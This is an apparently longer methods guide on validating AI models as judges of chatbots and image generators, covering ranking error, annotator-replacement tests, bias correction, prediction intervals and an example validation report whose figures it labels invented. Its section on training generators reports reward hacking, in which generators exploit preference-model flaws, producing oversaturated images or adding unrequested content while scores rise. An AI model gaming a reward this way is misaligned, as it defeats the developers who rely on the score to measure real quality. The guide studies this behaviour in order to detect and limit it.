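The easiest claim to check is that a judge ranks the tested systems as people do, but a few very good or very bad systems can produce most of the correlation. High agreement on single items doesn't guarantee the right ranking either, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* by working out the worst case. Suppose people mark each output good or bad, and the judge agrees with them on 90% of every system's outputs. Its errors could all be bad outputs marked good for system A and good outputs marked bad for system B. A's score would then be 10 points too high and B's 10 points too low, so B could be almost 20 points better and still rank lower. Leading systems often differ by only one or two points, and a judge would need about 99% agreement to rule out a wrong order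 when the gap is that small. Real errors are rarely so one-sided. Researchers can check this for their own judge by counting its errors on each system's outputs and reporting how often it orders two systems correctly for gaps of different sizes.

The match may also fail for new systems, particularly if they are better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on tasks with two possible answers, marking systems against the judge's answers exactly reverses their ranking if every system gets all the items the judge gets right, plus some others. This happens because each additional correct answer counts as a mistake. In a more realistic test, they marked ten leading models on a multiple-choice exam using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which were 79% correct. The resulting order differed strongly from the true one. An image judge that misreads small lettering could similarly mark down the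 first generator that renders it correctly.

A model that agrees with people on one set of items may also agree with them less on new ones. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared models with people on 20 text datasets and found that a model's reliability varied with the quality it judged and with the expertise of the human raters. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, report that chatbot rankings from the judge Gemma 4 26B had a rho of 0.98 with Arena's votes but 0.77 with votes from ComparIA, a French-language site. The two sites also had different chatbots, so language may not explain the whole drop. The best check uses items from the intended use and, as Arena did for AutoEval, systems that appeared after the researchers fixed the judge and its prompt.

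A judge that passes such a test may still reproduce the wrong ranking. An online shop, for example, wants pictures that its customers like, and the votes of AI enthusiasts may not predict that well. The shop needs labels from its customers, and those customers must agree with each other to some extent. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12 for people's agreement on two sets of image preferences, so there was little shared taste for a judge to reproduce.

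Finally, knowing the order of the systems is often not enough. Someone deciding whether a better generator is worth twice the price needs to know how much better it is. Kargi and Salinas had eight open-weight models judge head-to-head comparisons between 55 chatbots. The judges' rankings correlated with the human one at 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average. They mostly rated strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low, which exaggerated the gaps between them. A developer who needs to know the size of the gaps also needs to know the error in the ratings.

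### What each use requires

No standard sets the agreement that a judge needs, and the levels in this table are only rules of thumb:

| Use | Most relevant evidence | Level to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | Share of system pairs in the human order, by rating gap, on later systems | About 95% at the smallest gap that the site presents as a real difference |
| Choosing a generator for one kind of task | The same share within that category | About 95% at a gap that would change the choice, with people comparing the finalists |
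| Picking the best of several images | Agreement on images by the same generator for the same prompt | Clearly better results than the current way of picking |
| Training a generator | Human ratings of the generator's new images during training | No level measured beforehand is enough |
| Studying human taste | The spread of answers in each group of people | As close to the group as a second sample of people from it |

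A judge that is wrong on a third of single pairs can still produce a usable leaderboard, provided its errors don't favour particular systems, because a leaderboard averages over many pairs. Picking one image from several involves no such averaging. If quality is roughly normally distributed and the judge's scores correlate with it at $r$ among images for the same prompt, the image it scores highest out of eight will on average be about $1.42r$ standard deviations better than a random pick. On GPT-Image-1's pictures, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39. If that also held within prompts, the gain would be 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 for a perfect judge. The judge would still be useful if the alternative were a random pick.

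Often, though, the alternative is better than random. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten judges pick the best of ten text responses, including the model's default answer, generated without random sampling. All ten judges beat random picking, but four did worse than always using the default answer.

Two versions of the judge Skywork-Critic were only about four points apart on RewardBench, but at picking responses the smaller one scored 0.04 and the larger one 0.18. Zhou and colleagues think RewardBench is easier because its pairs come from different models, whose styles can reveal which answer is better. Hu and colleagues' results on images are consistent with this explanation, since judges did worse when both pictures came from the same generator.

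In research on taste, a model that always picks the majority's choice has the highest possible agreement with a group, but its answers hide the group's division. For such studies, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which a model fails if adding its answers makes the panel noticeably more consistent. They also suggest testing the model separately within each group of people.

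### Training a generator on the judge's scores

Training a generator on a judge's scores can destroy the agreement that researchers measured beforehand, because the generator learns to make images unlike those in the test. Suppose the judge's score equals an image's quality plus 0.2 times its colour saturation, both in standard deviations, and the two are uncorrelated in the test images. The score then correlates with quality at $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.98. If training raises saturation by ten standard deviations and lowers quality by one, the score rises by one point even though the images are worse. The test couldn't detect this because it contained no images that saturated.

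*Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator to score well on HPSv2, a model that predicts human preferences between images. The score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160, and the colours became severely oversaturated. Kao and colleagues describe a generator trained with the newer HPSv3. When a prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person, and the image still scored highly.

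Researchers call this reward hacking, and adding more judges or votes has not fully solved it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining several reward models helped only partly, because different models made the same mistake of scoring images with visible artifacts too highly. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the researchers trained a reward model on about 5 million pairs of votes from Arena, covering more than 100 generators. They still added separate scores for requested content and unwanted additions, and a penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they had seen.

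Picking the best of eight images is a much weaker form of optimisation than training on the judge's scores, because the judge can only choose among images the generator already makes. In training, the generator can keep moving towards whatever the judge overrates, so developers need people to rate its latest images at intervals. They should stop training or change the reward when the human ratings no longer rise with the judge's scores.

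### The alternative annotator test

A developer who wants a yes-or-no answer about replacing people as labellers can use the alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, compare that person's label with the labels of the remaining people, and compare the model's label with the same ones. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. For ratings, it depends on the distance from their ratings.
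2. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person ($\rho^f$), and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
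4. Repeat the comparison for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Count the people whom the model "beats". It passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model is closer than one crowdworker on 19 of 100 items, the crowdworker is closer on 15, and they are equally close on 66. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.81. If $d_i$ is 1 when only the person's label counts as at least as close, -1 when only the model's does and 0 otherwise, the test statistic is

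$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{-0.04 - 0.10}{0.585/\sqrt{100}} = -2.39,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. The p-value is about 0.009, so the model beats this crowdworker if the result survives the correction. Without the allowance, the p-value would be about 0.25. Passing can therefore mean that the model is only slightly worse than a person and much cheaper.

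The correction is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%, even when the tests depend on each other. With three people, it sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 respectively. The largest p-value within its limit counts as a win, and so do all smaller ones.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, two of which involve images. In one, six trained annotators had rated five features of skin lesions that matter for detecting melanoma:

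| Model | Pearson's r with people | People beaten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 6 of 6 | Pass |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 4 of 6 | Pass |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 1 of 6 | Fail |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0 of 6 | Fail |

The correlations are almost the same, but one model beat every human rater and another beat none. The paper describes almost all models as passing here, but its results show that two of the four failed. The outcome also depended on the feature. All four models passed on colour features, such as the number of colours in a lesion, but struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders.

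In the other image dataset, 50 crowdworkers described tangrams, figures made of simple geometric pieces, in their own words. Closeness here meant similarity between descriptions. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat 66% of the crowdworkers and passed. The other three models beat 8% to 20%, though their average similarity to people was within 0.02 of Flash's.

The test requires the same people to label all the items, which large crowdsourced datasets rarely provide. Omar and colleagues, who include all three of the test's inventors, removed this requirement. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many random redraws of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the redraws, the replacement lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus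 the human alpha.

The study tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The count of 95 is somewhat inflated, since trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

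The image results show how much a pass depends on the human labels. On Flickr8k, where experts rated how well captions fit photographs, human agreement was 0.87 and no model passed. The best one lowered the panel's agreement to 0.85, which exceeded the allowed loss of 0.013. On the two sets of image preferences, where human agreement was 0.12, the strongest models left it about the same. But even random labels can pass once human agreement falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and to collect better labels otherwise.

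One of the image datasets also has known correct answers, so it can be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Both tests compare the model with one member of a panel. A model that passes them could replace one rater, but its label may still be much less reliable than the average of five raters' labels.

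### A correlation threshold and a kappa threshold

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judge models in two steps. The models marked 1,994 text answers against reference answers, as three experts had done. To pass the first step, a judge needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 did. The second step used kappa to compare each judge's agreement with individual experts to the experts' agreement with each other, which averaged 0.801. Only 27 judges passed both steps.

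The paper gives an invented example of a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low. This judge passes the first step with a correlation of 0.95 but fails the second with a kappa of 0.45.

However, the figure of 27 depends heavily on the cutoff. Han and colleagues passed judges whose kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average, and they estimated that standard deviation from just three pairs of experts. With a cutoff of half a standard deviation, 18 judges would have passed, and with a cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 would have. The alternative annotator test is better in this respect because it uses the variation between items to assess whether a difference could be due to chance.

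Four of the 27 judges agreed with the experts noticeably more than the experts agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call them "super-consistent" and wonder whether they oversimplify. Such consistency is probably an advantage when marking answers against a reference, since single experts also make errors. The tasks were also unusually clear. Few sets of image preferences have a human kappa close to 0.80, so the pass rate of 27 out of 54 can't be used to estimate how many image judges would pass.

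### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A judge doesn't have to replace people completely. Suppose it approves 72% of 5,000 images from a new generator. People check a random 200 of the images and approve 64%, while the judge approves 70% of the same 200. The judge is about 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 66%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, uses

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j),$$

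where $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the human one, $N$ is the number of images that only the judge scored and $n$ is the number that people scored too. The correction removes the judge's average bias for that generator, whatever its cause. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach and builds the judge's rates of true and false approvals into the estimate. If a judge approves 90% of good images and 20% of bad ones, for example, and approves 62% overall, then 60% of the images are good.

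How many human labels this saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's scores and the human ones on single items. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for scores with two values, no unbiased method can make $n$ human labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many items the judge scores. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. A judge that is no better at a task than the model it evaluates can therefore save at most half of the human labels. In their experiments, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

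The limit of one half doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. This may be true of images, since a model can notice a sixth finger without being able to draw a hand. But the general formula still applies, and it gives only a small gain at the agreement rates that image judges reach. If a generator wins half of its comparisons and the judge's errors are balanced, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 74.4% of text-to-image pairs in Hu and colleagues' benchmark, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.49. At that level, 100 human labels plus unlimited verdicts from the judge are about as informative as 131 human labels alone. Making them as informative as 200 would take about 85% agreement.

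### Prediction intervals for a judge's ratings

A developer with no human votes on a new system can still estimate how far a model judge's rating is likely to be from the human rating. Kargi and Salinas do this for chatbots in two steps.

They first correct the stretched gaps, which probably arise because even a narrow lead in the judge's scores counts as a full win. Their method, Soft-Elo, splits the win instead, as AutoEval does. It gives an answer that leads by $s$ points a share of

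$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}},$$

and chooses $\beta$ to fit human votes on other chatbots. For the judge Qwen3.5 27B, a lead of one point counts as 65% of a win and a lead of four points as 92%. Averaged over the eight judges, the error in the ratings fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, while the order of the chatbots hardly changed.

The second step, conformal prediction, measures the remaining error on chatbots that have both human and judge ratings. Kargi and Salinas divided each chatbot's error by the sampling uncertainty of its rating and sorted the results for 27 chatbots. For a 90% interval, they took the 26th smallest result and multiplied it by the new chatbot's uncertainty. On the other 28 chatbots, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge.

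With the best judge, the typical interval was about 74 points wide, or 37 points either way. When two systems are 37 points apart, people prefer the better one in only 55% of comparisons, so an interval this wide can show roughly where a new system belongs on a leaderboard but not whether it is better than the systems ranked next to it.

The intervals also depend on the new chatbot resembling the earlier ones and facing similar prompts. When Kargi and Salinas reused the error measurements from one set of Arena votes, the 90% intervals contained only 71% of the human ratings in a newer set and 82% on the French site. Measuring the errors again on the new data raised both figures to about 94%. This remeasurement requires human ratings of some systems in the new setting, but not of the system being tested. Nobody seems to have tried the method on image generators yet.

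### Sending doubtful items to people

Another way to combine the two is to let judges decide the clear cases and have people decide the rest. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score called SCUR for sorting the cases. Several models judge each item, and a majority vote decides. The score then combines three warning signs:

- $z^U$ is high if the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
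- $z^C$ is high if individual judges are unsure, or if their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict.
- $z^S$ is high if the verdict shifts when the answers change places or the instructions change.

Each sign is a percentile relative to other items, and

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \left[(1 - z^U)(1 - z^C)(1 - z^S)\right]^{1/3}.$$

Calculating it requires no human labels, but it does require the probabilities that each model assigns to its possible verdicts. Ba and colleagues tested it on five text benchmarks:

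| Benchmark | Panel's error rate, all items | Half with the lowest SCUR | Half with the lowest risk by the best simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

If people judged the riskier half of the Chatbot Arena items, the panel's errors would affect about 10% of all items, compared with 17% if people judged a random half. Simpler scores, such as the uncertainty in the panel's average probability, sort the items nearly as well as SCUR and would provide most of this benefit.

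SCUR has a particular advantage on items where the judges agree but are wrong. On one Arena item, every judge picked the answer that the voter had rejected. Checking for disagreement would have missed the error, but SCUR gave the item a risk score of 0.97 because the verdicts were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. Still, nearly one in five of the "safe" Arena verdicts contradicted the voter, and Ba and colleagues warn against treating a low risk score as a guarantee.

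The remaining errors could also all favour the same system. The human labels can't reveal this, because they cover only the doubtful half. A developer who sorts items this way should also have people check a random sample of the accepted ones.

### A validation report for an image judge

The following example shows what a developer could publish about a judge. **The numbers are invented.** An online shop wants to rank new image generators without asking its customers every time. It has fixed the judge's version and prompt, and shows the judge every pair of images in both orders.

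| Item in the report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Systems | 16 generators, 4 of them released after the shop fixed the judge's prompt |
| Images | 3,600 pairs, divided equally between products, portraits and posters |
| Raters | 60 customers, with five votes per pair and no ties allowed |
| Agreement between two customers | 64% (Krippendorff's alpha 0.28) |
| Agreement between the judge and one customer | 66% |
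| Agreement between the judge and the majority of five | 75% (Cohen's kappa 0.50), with a ceiling of about 91% |
| Pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order | 8%, left out of the agreement rates; counting them as errors lowers the 75% to 69% |
| Spearman's rho across generators | 0.91 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.97) |
| Rho without the two weakest generators | 0.86 (0.61 to 0.95) |
| Pairs of generators in the human order | 105 of 120 |
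| Those more than 50 rating points apart | 78 of 80 |
| Those up to 50 points apart | 27 of 40 |
| Those that include a newer generator | 46 of 54 |
| Average error of the judge's ratings | 22 points, with a 90% prediction interval of ±60 |
| Wins of the generator made by the judge's developer | 57% according to the judge, 50% according to customers |
| Agreement on two images by the same generator | 58% of 400 additional pairs |
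| Alternative annotator test | Beats 4 of 5 customers on 100 pairs, with an allowance of 0.1 |

The report also gives the results by category:

| Category | Agreement with the majority | Spearman's rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78% | 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| Portraits | 77% | 0.90 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Posters | 70% | 0.71 | 0.33 to 0.89 |

The 91% ceiling assumes that customers split in the same proportion on every pair. The judge is well below that ceiling, so many of its errors come from the judge itself and not from noise in the votes. It can still pass the alternative annotator test because it agrees with a customer slightly more often than another customer does.

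With these results, the shop can use the judge to draw up a shortlist of generators for product pictures. It can mostly trust the judge's order when two generators are more than 50 points apart. For closer pairs, the judge is right only about two thirds of the time, so customers should choose between them. At a gap of 50 points, customers would prefer the better generator in 57% of comparisons, and about 190 direct votes are enough to distinguish that from an even split.

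The judge favours its own developer's generator by seven percentage points, or roughly 50 rating points, so customers should rate that generator themselves. They should also do their own ranking of the generators for posters, because the interval there is too wide to rely on. For picking the best of several images by one generator, 58% agreement is only a little better than guessing. The report contains no evidence about training a generator on the judge's scores.

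The results apply only to this version of the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chatbots, Kargi and Salinas found that changing the judge moved Gemini 2.5 from second place to eighth. The shop should therefore repeat the test before it switches to a new version of the judge or ranks generators that are clearly better than the original 16.
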